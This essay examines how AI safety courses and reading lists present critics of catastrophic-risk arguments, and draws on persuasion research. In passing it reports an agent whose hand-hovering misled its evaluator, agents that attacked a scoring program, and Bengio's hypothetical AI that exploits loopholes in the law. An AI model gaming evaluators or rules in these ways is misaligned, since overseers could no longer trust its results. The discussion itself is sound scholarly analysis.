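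The course does less well on the strength of the opposing arguments. Carlsmith's argument is long and careful, but Lazar, Howard and Narayanan were answering a one-sentence public statement, so students would see a detailed case beside a reply to something else. The closest thing to a direct reply is an optional series of blog posts about Carlsmith's report. Shields and colleagues found the same problem with Thomson and Marquis on abortion. The instructors do tell students that Carlsmith responded in the comments under one of the posts, so students who follow the links can read an exchange between the two sides.

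One commenter suggested adding Hinton and Bengio for week 10, with LeCun as a counterpoint, because the three shared the Turing Award. The suggestion has some appeal, but a shared prize is a poor reason to choose which arguments to teach. LeCun's comments to Russell about safeguards would have been more useful to the class than his credentials.

Open Philanthropy's funding evidently did not prevent this syllabus from including critics. But this is only one case, and philosophers assign objections to nearly every view they teach, so it is weak evidence about the grants' effects elsewhere.

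An earlier computer science course at Princeton, *AI Safety & Alignment*, also had a separate heading for criticism of AI risk among the technical topics on its reading page. Such a heading means somebody has to look for critics, but it groups people by what they oppose. Narayanan, Pope and Gebru could all appear under it, and a class that covered all three in one session would probably spend it finding out that they disagree with one another. Students can also easily forget objections that are confined to one session. A week on control would be more interesting if students still had to answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objections.

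A later version of the course, Princeton's *COS 598A*, avoids this by having students debate the papers they read, some as critics and others as proponents. Someone therefore has to find the weaknesses in each paper, including those the instructor likes. Mill would have preferred critics who believed their own objections to students assigned the role. But the students can criticize a paper published last month, before any real opponent has responded to it.

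### Critics throughout

Courses that follow the third pattern give critics no special place because critics help to set the questions. In 2025, the political scientist Henry Farrell posted a draft syllabus for a master's course on the political economy of AI. It opens with four rival accounts. Three are the texts that Stanford's governance course assigns. The fourth is an article by Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, who see large models as "cultural and social technologies", roughly a new way for people to use what others have written and learned.

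The two lists are probably related. Both call the opening topic an "AI transition", and both credit Narayanan and Kapoor's essay to the Knight Foundation, although the Knight First Amendment Institute published it. Copying spread the omissions in Ngo's list from one student group to another, but here it seems to have carried a skeptic's work from one list to the other.

Farrell keeps assigning critics after the first week. In week 2, students read an article on why transformative AI is very hard to achieve, and in week 6 they read the first chapter of Crawford's *Atlas of AI*, which Hendrycks cites for harms he then sets aside. In the week on AGI, they read Bengio and colleagues on managing extreme risks and the chapter "AI's False Gods" from the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. Farrell's is the only one of these courses that clearly assigns a present-harms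 critic's own writing on AGI alongside work by someone worried about catastrophe.

Assigning critics so often leaves less room for the catastrophic-risk case. Farrell's students meet that case in *AI 2027*, in a short article by Bengio and others, and near the end in a strategy paper that Hendrycks co-wrote. They don't read Bostrom or Carlsmith, so they may finish the course unable to explain why a system with an ordinary goal might resist being switched off. Farrell says he aims to give students a "doubtlessly partial and imperfect" sense of the debates. The omission is defensible because his subject is political economy, but a safety researcher could fairly make the same complaint about this list that skeptics make about AGISF.

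Stanford's CS120, taught by Max Lamparth, mixes the subjects differently. Its fall 2025 schedule moves between fairness, data, attacks on models, mental health and the oversight of advanced AI, with a lecture in week 4 called "Needs for AI Safety Today: Beyond the Hype". The last lecture was to come from Deb Raji, who led the paper on auditing that Gebru co-wrote. Another lecture's title includes the questions of what intelligence is and "does it want", so the usual dispute about goals is likely to come up. Attendance at that lecture was optional, although it was an ordinary class in the Stanford (2024) schedule. Unusually, students could therefore skip a question central to the loss-of-control argument.

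In both years the course page carried a statement that white men from rich countries had written much of the recent work on existential risk, especially on longtermism. The staff say they deliberately chose a broader range of scholars, and they ask students to consider how each writer's social position informs their views. Gebru and Torres make this point more harshly. The staff's advice is sound as long as students apply it to every writer, including critics, and then judge the argument itself.

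In *Your AI safety focus is downstream of your AGI timeline*, a learner who worked through the course alone reports that its first reading was "Hard Choices in AI Safety" by Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, apparently the 2021 paper on the politics of defining "safe". This gave critics a prominent place, but the learner was not persuaded. He noticed that the paper never discusses AGI, and concluded that its advice suits a world in which AI spreads gradually. If AI is about to become extremely powerful, he argued, consulting everybody affected would be like holding council hearings while a firestorm burns down the city.

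The comparison only works if the fire has started, which skeptics dispute. It also leaves out why the paper is useful to someone who expects fast progress. People still have to decide who may stop a test and who hears about a failure, and those decisions matter more when there is less time. But the learner's complaint is understandable, because he read a critique of narrow technical safety research before the course had covered any, and the paper doesn't cover the danger that worried him most. Putting a critic first works better when students also read an opponent, as in the first weeks at Harvard and in Stanford's governance course.

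According to the learner, Lamparth believes that the same research can address both near-term and long-term problems. If so, his course has a reason to mix them. Mixing them may also make the conflict over priorities harder to see, because students who expect the two sides to be reconciled have less reason to ask what happens when there is only enough money for one.

### No critic at all

The fourth pattern rarely describes a whole course. More often, a course assigns one group of critics and leaves out another. Barak's course, Stanford's governance course, Farrell's draft and the Princeton seminar list none of the essays by Belrose, Pope or Turner. The seminar took place in 2023, before most of those essays appeared, but timing doesn't explain the omission in the other three.

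One likely reason is that optimists wrote for blogs and forums, in reply to arguments that most students outside the field have never met. A political scientist who wants to pair *AI 2027* with an opposing view will find Narayanan and Kapoor's essay easier to assign, because it explains everything from the beginning. Students can therefore leave a carefully balanced course believing that there are only two positions, either that AI will be extremely powerful and dangerous or that it will progress slowly and be manageable. The teacher or a student has to raise the possibility that AI will be both extremely powerful and manageable, because the readings don't cover it.

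Some courses leave out critics focused on present harms for a stated reason. The earlier Princeton safety course omits the literature on fairness because, according to its page, those "very important topics" are the main subject of other courses at the university. Shields and colleagues accept this defense of one-sided courses, and it is sound for fairness itself, since a student who takes both courses will learn how to measure bias and how to study misaligned goals. But neither course is about which problem deserves more attention, so the student could pass both without having to think about that disagreement.

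## Does answering an objection amount to presenting it fairly?

Newcomers who never read a critic's work as part of their assigned reading may still find the critics' arguments in a list of objections, each followed by a reply. Alan Turing used this format in 1950 to defend the idea that machines might think. It helps readers who have a particular doubt and want to know whether anyone has considered it.

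A list of this kind automatically passes the test of presence. It nearly always fails the test of the last word, because whoever writes the list also writes the replies. The lists vary a lot in how strongly they state the objections and how closely they keep to the objectors' own words.

### Three lists

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio answers 13 objections, addressing each reply to the people who hold that view, such as those who think superintelligence will be kind to us. Most of his replies take a long paragraph or more. He concedes a good deal, including that chatbots at the time reasoned and planned less well than people, and that releasing models openly may have been doing more good than harm. He mentions debating his friend Yann LeCun in the introduction but names no critic in the entries, so readers can't easily look up who made which argument.

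The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy sorts 35 objections into six categories in his 2021 survey *AI Risk Skepticism*. Most get only a few sentences, including his reply. Before presenting them, he spends several pages on why people become skeptics. His explanations include having the wrong expertise, not having read the literature, and making a living from AI, so readers see reasons to discount skeptics before they see the objections. He calls skeptics smart and ethical, but he also compares AI risk "denialism" to the denial of climate change.

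Yampolskiy later wrote another article on the subject with Ambartsoumean. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI, condensed it into six short entries in *Rebutting Skeptical Arguments About AI Existential Risks*. Every entry begins with what "skeptics" say or expect and ends with a reply of a few sentences. PauseAI concludes that skeptics' arguments "generally exhibit flawed reasoning".

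The third list is the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Resources for Introduction* tells readers to look there for objections the book "couldn't do justice to", and invites them to submit a question if something important is missing. This is an advantage over the other lists, because objectors themselves can add an objection. Yudkowsky and Soares still write the answers, and they don't expect anyone to read the whole supplement. For some basic doubts, such as whether there is a practical ceiling on intelligence, *Resources for Chapter 1* sends readers back to the book.

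Yudkowsky and Soares can be generous to people who disagree with them. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they say that they, too, are technology enthusiasts who feel affection for future artificial minds. Skeptics would see less of their own view in *Resources for Chapter 12*, which includes a question about whether we must take some risk, since nobody can ever prove a superintelligence safe. The person asking already accepts that superintelligence is coming and is dangerous, which many critics deny.

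A long list of answers can also make a dispute look more settled than it is. Lawfare's review of the book notes its extensive online resources for objections but still treats three questions as open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system.

### Two objections in their owners' words

Yampolskiy quotes a post in which LeCun repeats his argument that engineers have no reason to build a desire for power into AI and would have to be "extremely stupid and careless" to leave out obvious safeguards.

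PauseAI states the objection as "AI systems just optimize goals we give them, and cannot act independently". The LeCun passage that Yampolskiy quotes is instead about what engineers would choose to build, and its point about safeguards would be unnecessary if machines couldn't act independently. Yampolskiy also quotes scholars who think only humans can have goals, so some people do hold the view PauseAI describes. PauseAI's entry is therefore a weak man, though it would be a strawman if a reader took it for LeCun's view.

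Yampolskiy's own entry presents LeCun fairly, but his reply is poor. He says in one sentence that LeCun dismisses research showing that such drives do appear, and he doesn't mention the safeguards.

Bengio gives a much better answer, in an entry for people who think companies will build only well-behaved AI. Suppose a company tells a system to cut its costs by a fifth without breaking the law. Unless there is an easy way to do both, the system has to search for a reading of the law that permits what the legislators meant to forbid, as clever lawyers already do. Engineers can close each loophole they find, but Bengio doubts that they would get many attempts with a system smarter than they are. Students would benefit from reading this beside LeCun's post, because Bengio answers what LeCun actually said.

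The other objection is about values. PauseAI writes that skeptics "expect that beneficial values will emerge naturally as AI gets smarter", much as humans have made moral progress. It replies that nobody can guarantee this without a concerted effort.

The blogger Alexander Kruel, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, argues that AI systems come out of research and development, and that each new generation has to be better than rival products at understanding and doing what people mean, or it will not survive testing and the market. He relies on developers and customers rejecting bad systems, which is a kind of concerted effort, so PauseAI's reply doesn't affect his argument. Yampolskiy's reply does, because he points out that most software survives the market despite its poor quality. The view PauseAI answers has real supporters, including scholars who expect superintelligence to be benevolent because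 people have become less violent. So this entry is also a weak man, and it leaves out the version closest to what optimists about current models argue.

Bengio gives the fairest statement of the present-harms critics' view. He says people have asked him to stop talking about catastrophe because it would "suck all the air out of the room" and distract from harms that AI is already doing to human rights. Bender and Hanna would recognize this as their objection. He replies that nobody stops discussing climate change to focus on child labor, that recent bills tend to cover both kinds of risk, and that both groups want regulation and should unite. The point about bills is useful evidence. But he also says he would understand the request if the critics could show that catastrophe is impossible, and their complaint about priorities doesn't depend on showing that.

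Yampolskiy gives the same objection one sentence and no separate reply. PauseAI leaves it out.

### One objection at a time

Even a perfectly worded list has a weakness, because it considers objections one at a time. Bengio says he is answering arguments for a "no worry" conclusion, and that this conclusion requires very strong evidence. Nearly every objection fails by that standard. But most critics want to show that a catastrophe is less likely than people think, and several objections that each fall short of proof may do that together.

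Suppose a catastrophe requires four things to happen, and each has a 50 percent chance once the ones before it have happened. The chance of all four is about 6 percent. If a skeptic says of each one that it can't happen, a writer answering the objections one by one can truthfully reply each time that it might well happen, and readers may come away thinking that the catastrophe is likely.

In the same survey, Yampolskiy quotes Michael Shermer, who founded the Skeptics Society, making roughly this argument. Shermer says that doomsday scenarios involve "a long sequence of if-then contingencies", any of which might fail. Yampolskiy uses him as an example of a professional skeptic, in the pages on why people become skeptics, and leaves the argument out of his list. A defender of the catastrophic-risk case could reply that there are many routes to catastrophe, which raises the total probability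 again. Yampolskiy himself stresses the number of routes, so he had a good answer available.

Yampolskiy treats the programmer Maciej Cegłowski worse. He says some of Cegłowski's arguments are too weak to describe and prints only their names, including "Einstein's Cat" and "Emus". The cat argument is that Einstein could not have got an unwilling cat into a carrier by being clever. The example is a joke, but it illustrates that intelligence doesn't automatically bring control, which Narayanan and Kapoor later argued seriously. A reader who sees only the name will assume the argument doesn't need an answer.

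### What inoculation does

Yampolskiy ends by discussing how to reduce skepticism. He repeats the researcher Seth Baum's suggestions for correcting misinformation about superintelligence, one of which is to "inoculate with advance warnings". The word "inoculate" comes from psychology, where William McGuire proposed that people can become resistant to an argument by first meeting a weakened form of it, as a vaccine prepares the body for a virus.

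McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, tested this on 168 students at the University of Illinois. He chose four health beliefs that students rarely heard anyone question, for example that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year. The students, who thought they were helping to develop a test of analytical ability, read three kinds of message, each about 600 words long. A supportive message gave two reasons for a belief. A refutation mentioned two arguments against the belief and explained what was wrong with them. An attack made two arguments against the belief at full strength. Afterward the students rated their agreement with each belief from 1 to 15.

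| What students read about a belief | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.44 |
| Attack only | 9.94 |
| Support, then attack | 10.54 |
| Refutation, then attack with the same arguments | 12.16 |
| Refutation, then attack with new arguments | 9.96 |
| Support and refutation, then attack with new arguments | 11.25 |
| Attack, then refutation of the same arguments | 12.31 |

Refuting arguments in advance protected the belief almost completely against those arguments, but not at all against new ones. Earlier experiments in which the attack came two days or a week later did find protection against new arguments, perhaps because students had time to think of arguments of their own. Students who read only supportive messages agreed most strongly when no attack followed (13.48), but an attack lowered their agreement nearly as far as if they had read nothing beforehand. A survey on the last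 day of a one-sided course could therefore make the course look very successful.

The bottom row of the table shows that students who read the full-strength attack before the refutation ended up about as convinced as those who read the refutation first. If that holds for courses, a teacher who wants students to accept the catastrophic-risk case loses little by assigning a critic's own text before the reply.

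Inoculation works whether or not the belief is true. One of the four beliefs McGuire tested was that everyone should have a chest X-ray every year to detect tuberculosis, which American doctors no longer recommend. Inoculating students against skeptics would help them if the skeptics were spreading plain misinformation, but in an open dispute it may make students resist a good argument because they once read a poor version of it.

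In *Sixty Years Later* (2023), Fransen, Mollen and colleagues repeated McGuire's first inoculation experiment with 679 Dutch students. Some students read an essay of 700 to 800 words that either refuted objections to a belief or only supported it, while others read nothing. Two to seven days later, they all read an attack on the belief. Agreement fell by 1.40 points in the refutation group, 2.40 in the support group and 2.22 in the group that had read no essay. The differences were small to medium (f = 0.26 for refutation against support and 0.21 for refutation against no essay; by convention, 0.10 is small and 0.25 medium). The result was weaker for one of the two beliefs, about the benefits of antibiotics, where the refutation group did not differ reliably from the group that had read no essay.

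A warning alone may also have some effect. *Forewarned and forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) cites an earlier review of 12 studies in which people warned before a message were less persuaded by it. PauseAI gives its readers this kind of warning when it tells them that skeptics reason badly.

### One-sided and two-sided messages

McGuire studied how a belief survives a later attack, while the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe asked whether mentioning the other side helps a persuader. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) summarizes his 1999 analysis, which combined the results of earlier experiments. Messages that raised opposing arguments and refuted them were slightly more persuasive than messages that ignored them (a correlation of 0.08 across 42 studies), but messages that mentioned opposing arguments without refuting them were slightly less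 persuasive than those that ignored them (−0.05 across 65 studies).

These effects are small. If half of all readers accept a message's conclusion, a correlation of 0.08 means that about 54 percent accept it after a message with refutations and 46 percent after a one-sided message. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 message design choices and found that the average effect of a choice was typically about 0.10. The effects also varied so much between studies that the option that was better on average could easily do worse in the next study.

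Still, the direction of O'Keefe's result gives advocates a reason to list objections with replies and to leave none unanswered. A fair course sometimes has to leave an objection unanswered, because some objections have no good answer yet. So a teacher can't tell whether a list is fair from how persuasive it is.

### From a short message to a course

These experiments differ from a course in length and format. McGuire's students spent five minutes on each message, while BlueDot's participants spend 25 hours on a course. Repetition might strengthen inoculation, but discussion might weaken it if someone in the group defends the critics.

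McGuire doubted that some of his results would apply to controversial beliefs, since people who know that others disagree have more reason to prepare. He also warned against applying them to people who choose what to read, or who hear arguments from friends or from an authority in the room. All three conditions are present in a course with optional readings. Quereshi and Strauss (1980), in *Immunization of a controverted belief through group discussion*, studied a setting closer to a reading group. Their results supported the idea that defending a disputed belief in a discussion makes people more resistant to persuasion.

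The dangers of AI are controversial in public, but they may be less so inside a particular course. BlueDot's participants, for example, tended to agree with one another. If such a group also reads no critics, its members may resemble McGuire's students, who were confident mainly because nobody had challenged them. This is a guess, but it should worry people who design courses to recruit. Graduates who have practiced answering only the objection "we can switch it off" may have no answer ready when they meet the view that AI is a normal technology.

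### What machine-learning researchers liked

In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) asked about 28 researchers to read or watch eight real introductory materials on AI safety. They chose the researchers at random from authors at three leading machine-learning conferences in 2021. Participants all went through the materials in the same order and knew who had written each one. They rated each item from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

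A series of blog posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ranked first, with an average liking score of 5.7. Gates's own talk about interviews with around 100 AI researchers (5.4) and an essay by Sam Bowman, who studies language models, came next. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard and Joe Carlsmith's talk on power-seeking AI ranked last, although both are popular among effective altruists. Participants often complained that materials were philosophical, speculative or focused on fear, and asked for evidence and more material from AI researchers.

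The study can't show that researchers accept the catastrophic-risk case when one of their own explains it. As commenters on LessWrong pointed out, Gates and Burns didn't ask whether anyone had changed their mind, and Steinhardt's posts barely mention existential risk, so people may have liked them because there was little to disagree with. The sample was also small, and the difference between the top two averages could easily be due to chance. Some of the ratings may reflect the writers' reputations, since everyone knew who they were.

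None of the eight items makes the case against worrying about catastrophe. The closest is a dialogue by John Schulman, then at OpenAI, between a skeptic and an advocate of alignment research. Gates and Burns introduced it to participants as "Some common misconceptions", so they were calling the skeptic mistaken before participants read it. One reader of the study objected to the assumption that the arguments were right and only the framing needed work. Gates answered that the interviews had explored why researchers disagree, and that researchers might simply have different goals.

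### A trial that would measure it

Gates and Burns didn't study a course, and the persuasion experiments used messages the researchers wrote or chose. None of this work shows how a course's treatment of critics changes its students' views, though a provider with many discussion groups could find out.

The experiment would assign groups at random to two versions of the same course. In one version, participants would read a list of objections with replies. In the other, they would spend the same time reading texts by Narayanan and Kapoor, Belrose and Pope, and Bender and Hanna, followed by shorter replies. Everything else would stay the same, including the facilitators' instructions.

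At the end of the course, participants would summarize each critic's view, and people who hold that view would grade the summaries without knowing which version of the course the writer had taken. Before the course, at the end and six months later, the provider would also record how likely participants think a catastrophe is.

The six-month survey should include a strong and a weak argument from each side, all new to the students. Students who have merely become resistant will reject both of the critics' arguments, while those who have learned to judge will be moved more by the strong one. O'Keefe's summary gives some reason to hope for the second result, because people who think harder about a message respond more to the quality of its arguments.

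The trial would need about 480 people, in about 30 groups of eight for each version, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. This assumes that group members influence one another a little (a correlation of 0.05 within groups). The trial would be more than three times the size of Ngo's 2021 round, but a provider that runs the course several times a year could pool the rounds. Detecting an effect as small as O'Keefe's 0.08 would require about 100 groups for each version.

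## Who has called the materials one-sided, and what was revised?

Most published complaints about one-sided teaching come from people who accept much of the case for catastrophic risk from AI or have taken a course on it. Outside critics have usually objected to the field's money, recruiting and research habits, and mentioned reading lists only in passing. Course designers can act much more easily on a specific complaint, such as that week 4 misdescribes an experiment, than on a
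general complaint that their movement is insular.

### Complaints from participants

An early complaint, made in 2022, led to a change in Ngo's AGISF curriculum. Someone who had studied the arguments at length and remained unconvinced objected to the word "deception". Ngo had written that in a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues, an agent learned to deceive the person evaluating it. The agent controlled the robot hand that Hendrycks later cited as evidence that AI can deceive us. It had learned to hover the hand between the camera and a ball, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it meant to fool anyone. Ngo changed the sentence to say that the agent's behavior had "misled" the evaluator, and added that deliberate deception was probably beyond the agents of the time.

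Ngo responded generously to the rest of the criticism, writing that he had designed AGISF mainly because the field explained the problem so badly. He added that he found neither Bostrom's *Superintelligence* nor Russell's *Human Compatible* very persuasive. His first guess was that the critic remained unconvinced partly because of an unusually high standard of rigor.

In an undated list of lessons from the course, written no earlier than September 2022, another participant wished AGISF had included more counterarguments to the classic case. The participant had heard that a Stanford group had "apparently" modified the curriculum to add some, but put a question mark after the remark.

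The Stanford revision may have happened, but the evidence is hearsay. Gabriel Mukobi, who founded Stanford AI Alignment in 2022, planned to have members do the standard AGISF readings by default, though he also considered a custom list. In June 2023 he wrote that the group had diverged significantly from some of his plans. He didn't say which ones, so the change might have been to the readings or to something unrelated, such as the meeting schedule.

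The student groups at Harvard and MIT did publish their revision. According to *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups*, the organizers started from Ngo's list and revised it with a lot of help from him and feedback from participants. They moved all the reading into a two-hour meeting, chose shorter texts, and dropped the projects and some topics, including governance. The main changes they list don't include adding any critics.

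In the results they also published, participants at Harvard rated the program 8.6 out of 10, and their average rating of how much they were considering a career in AI safety rose from 4.7 to 7.4. The organizers admit that some of the rise probably reflects who stayed, since about 40 percent dropped out. A recruiting program naturally asks about careers, but organizers who judge their program by that question have little reason to assign readings by a good skeptic, because the score goes down if the skeptic persuades anybody.

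A 2023 post about recruiting students, first drafted in December 2022, makes the broadest complaint from inside the field. It warns that organizers may promote compelling but flawed arguments and neglect opposing ones. People in a reading group may defer to the facilitator, or skim the texts and leave believing the conclusion without understanding the reasoning behind it. Some may never have engaged with a strong counterargument.

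The author suggests asking participants to make a strong case for and against each claim, inviting disagreement, and not using conversations to persuade people. These are good suggestions, though a beginner who has read only one side will struggle to make a strong case for the other. The author also gives reasons not to bother. People may do useful work without having their own view of why AI safety matters, and some who examine the arguments may end up confused and do nothing. That could be true, but a course that relied on it would be leaving participants uninformed so that they stay useful.

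A reader raised a similar point with the organizers of a course on existential risk in general. The organizers had said they would introduce the subject without tying it to a particular philosophy, but the reader thought nearly all of the content came from effective altruism or longtermism. The reader asked whether the neutral description was meant to make the course even-handed or to recruit people. They saw advantages in recruiting, but thought it would narrow the range of acceptable readings.

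### The 2023 philosophy course

The fullest public argument about balance was over an undergraduate course. In summer 2023 the philosopher Eleni Angelou posted the syllabus for "Philosophy and the Challenge of the Future", which she was about to teach at Queens College in New York. She wanted an alternative introduction to AI safety that drew on philosophy and the social study of science and technology, and didn't simply copy BlueDot's curriculum. The 15 weekly topics included the singularity, AI and consciousness, and whether we owe anything to the future, but none was about objections. She planned to recommend BlueDot's course near the end of the semester, hoping that some students would make a career of AI safety.

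One reader asked how far the course would acknowledge that some people disagree "very vigorously". This reader expected to side with Angelou at least 80 percent of the time, but worried that students would be unable to distinguish between an uncontroversial fact, a claim she was confident about but her colleagues might think crazy, and her best guess. Nearly all the required reading seemed to come from the forum's own perspective or from effective altruism, which made the reader doubt that she was drawing these distinctions clearly.

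This complaint is more precise than a call to add some critics, and a syllabus alone can't show whether a course has addressed it. An instructor might draw all three distinctions in class every week while assigning only texts she agrees with. Another might assign LeCun without telling students how many of her colleagues agree with him.

Other readers gave conflicting advice. One wanted Angelou to "teach the controversy" by including articles and tweets by LeCun throughout the course, along with the Nature editorial against doomsday talk. Another was unsure how much space to give criticisms that seemed unreasonable, and preferred to include the best considerations on every side rather than the most influential critics. A third wanted less material from effective altruism and suggested replacing it with technical work, including forecasts and a report by Ajeya Cotra on how training could lead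 to an AI takeover. That would have made the course less philosophical but no less one-sided.

Angelou later taught a version of the course online. She says in *Phil 122, Queens College, City University of New York, Spring 2025* (Angelou, 2025) that the class will consider the "possibility and likelihood" of an intelligence explosion, which suggests she treats it as an open question. Several readings come from *Human Compatible* and a collection on the ethics of AI edited by S. Matthew Liao. The full list is on the college's internal website, so outsiders can't tell whether she took any of the advice.

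### Reporters and academics

In July 2023, Nitasha Tiku of the Washington Post wrote that donors were paying for AI safety groups on about 20 campuses. Her article, which the Anchorage Daily News republished as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), reports that Open Philanthropy's fellowship could pay a student leader up to $80,000 a year. Gebru told her that "the conversation is just hijacked", and other critics called the movement unscientific.

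Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, agreed that harms such as algorithmic racism deserve a robust response. But he said that these harms and the speculative risks both arise because AI systems don't behave as their programmers intended. That explanation fits the hospital program that underestimated Black patients' needs, but not software that helps an employer underpay workers, since that software may be doing what the employer bought it to do. A course built on Levine's view would cover present harms but still leave out much of what Bender and Hanna object to.

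Tiku mentions the AGISF curriculum only briefly, as one of the resources available to student leaders, and doesn't assess its readings. Her most useful evidence about teaching comes from Mukobi's announcement of the Stanford group, where he wrote that it would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". He understandably wanted to protect the group's reputation in a field that some considered sketchy, but those professors were the people on campus best able to present the other side. By the time of the article, 100 students had completed the group's discussions.

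Students in a Stanford class on human extinction could hear a skeptic in person. Paul Edwards, who studied nuclear war and climate change for decades, had helped develop the class in 2018 with Steve Luby, a professor of medicine. Luby found the concerns about advanced AI persuasive. Edwards came to think there should be room for AI safety, but he dismissed the idea of AI taking over the computers it would need to end humanity, because he expected people to remain involved for another 20 or 30 years. Open Philanthropy had given the two men more than $1.5 million to start a research initiative, so its funding didn't depend on their agreeing.

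Not all the campus coverage was critical. Nyandoro's *Undergraduates Ramp Up Harvard AI Safety Team* describes a group of 35 students with a fellowship program for about 50 more.

The main academic study is *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, which Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published in *First Monday* in April 2024. They ask how a community worried about AI risk forms and sustains itself. A talk abstract from Princeton CITP, the technology policy center where Ahmed worked, lists the four areas they examined: online community-building through forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They conclude that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one community, whose ways of recruiting members and producing knowledge reinforce each other. Its members take jobs in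 industry, universities and policy organizations, which keeps their ideas in the global debate.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography, meaning research based on close observation of a group. It reports that Ahmed and colleagues found close-knit networks, shared jargon, a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk that everyone will come to think alike. It also criticizes them for proposing no standards for better research.

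None of the four areas is a curriculum, although career advice comes close. Ahmed and colleagues open with an imagined student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and ends up working on language models, but they don't compare what such groups assign with what critics have written. Their study therefore helps explain why a reading list might become one-sided, but it isn't evidence that any particular list is. Explaining how a belief began or spread also doesn't show that it is false. And AI safety prizes don't always reward agreement, as Pope's prize shows.

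Celia Ford wrote the most recent of these critiques, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, in late 2025. She argues that safety researchers have built a parallel world of nonprofits, forums and training programs, where work moves much faster than at universities but ideas get less scrutiny. Many of these researchers share friends, offices and funders. She quotes a paper that compares research on scheming AI with ape-language research 50 years ago, when researchers were too ready to see the results they badly wanted. Ford discloses that Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

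Her article is about research and funding, so it applies to courses only indirectly. If a small community writes most of the texts and also designs the courses, its habits are likely to show up in both.

One reader of Transformer called most of the critique "a few years out of date", because training programs no longer recruit mainly among effective altruists and BlueDot now buys ads on LinkedIn. Another pointed out that most scholars in MATS, a research training program, publish at a main conference, and that the *AI 2027* and normal-technology groups had worked closely together. A third thought that insularity is necessary for getting anything done, and criticized academia. But someone who runs a safety program agreed with Ford that the field spends too little time checking its assumptions.

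The reply about recruitment is fair to BlueDot, but it addresses who takes the course rather than what they read. People who find the course through LinkedIn read the same texts as everyone else. If anything, newcomers from outside the community need the critics' arguments more, because long-standing members have probably at least seen them on a forum. The collaboration between the *AI 2027* and normal-technology groups is a better answer because it produced a text that any course could assign.

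### Was there anything good to assign?

Defenders of one-sided lists often say that strong skeptical writing hardly existed. In the discussion of Angelou's course, a reader cited the scientist Michael Nielsen, who made this point in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023). Nielsen had read several serious works arguing that AI poses extraordinary risks, and was somewhat surprised to find nothing of similar depth arguing that the risks are mostly ordinary ones people know how to handle. He thought too many rebuttals relied on ridicule, and hoped someone insightful would fill the gap. In the meantime, he recommended three short pieces: Zador and LeCun's article, Grace's counterarguments, and AI researcher David Krueger's list of rules of thumb that the case for existential risk fails to meet.

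The reader who cited Nielsen took LeCun's place in the top three as proof that the criticism was weak, and said the other two writers were closer to safety researchers playing devil's advocate. That roughly describes Grace, who wants AI development to slow down, but it has no bearing on whether her objections are good.

Nielsen's remark was reasonable in 2023, and it explains why no course assigned a skeptical counterpart to *Superintelligence*, but not why courses left out shorter skeptical pieces. Reading courses rely on short pieces, and the Harvard and MIT groups deliberately chose texts that took no more than about 20 minutes to read. The remark also never applied to present-harms critics, who had published books and papers by 2021. It stopped applying to skeptics in April 2025, when Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay of the kind Nielsen had asked for.

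One of the readers wrote that the strongest criticism would come from someone who thinks the world offers too little leverage for a superintelligence to become much more powerful than people. Narayanan and Kapoor later made a version of this argument when they distinguished intelligence from power.

The other common reply is that a course should choose texts for their quality, regardless of how famous the critic is. The principle is reasonable, but the person judging a critic's quality usually disagrees with the critic already, and most of us find arguments against our own views a little weak. Course designers can partly guard against this by asking which text the critics themselves consider their best.

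Instructors could also apply the same standard to both sides. Ngo didn't find *Superintelligence* very persuasive, since it says too little about machine learning for such large claims. He still assigned a chapter of it because he thought it conveyed the core ideas reasonably well. That is a good reason to assign a text, and it would have justified assigning Zador and LeCun too.

### When should a teacher leave a question open?

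The readers of Angelou's syllabus had unknowingly joined an old debate in the philosophy of education about when teachers should present rival answers without steering students toward one. In *Controversial Issues and the Curriculum* (1981), Robert Dearden proposed that a question is controversial only if people can hold contrary views on it without being unreasonable. He rejected the view that widespread disagreement is enough, because then even the shape of the earth would be controversial if enough people insisted it was flat.

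Michael Hand defended Dearden's criterion in *What Should We Teach as Controversial?* (2008), mainly on the grounds that education should help students think rationally. A teacher who presents a settled matter as open gives students a false picture of the evidence, even if doing so is polite to people who disagree.

The reader who wanted LeCun on the syllabus because of his influence was applying the first criterion, while the reader who wanted the best considerations on every side was closer to Dearden's. If Dearden and Hand are right, LeCun's influence is no reason to treat his view as a serious possibility. Students should still learn that he holds it, since future engineers and voters will meet his arguments, but this is a fact about the debate and needs only a brief mention.

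Dearden's criterion doesn't justify a one-sided course, because "AI risk" covers many questions, some more settled than others. It is close to settled that a machine can do harm without aiming to dominate people. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently trying to understand a scoring program. Philosophers haven't quite settled whether a silicon mind could in principle match a human one, but little in the practical dispute depends on it. How likely training is to produce hidden long-term aims, and whether layered safeguards would hold under competition, are clearly open questions. The *AI 2027* and normal-technology groups agree on many facts but still expect the coming decade to go very differently.

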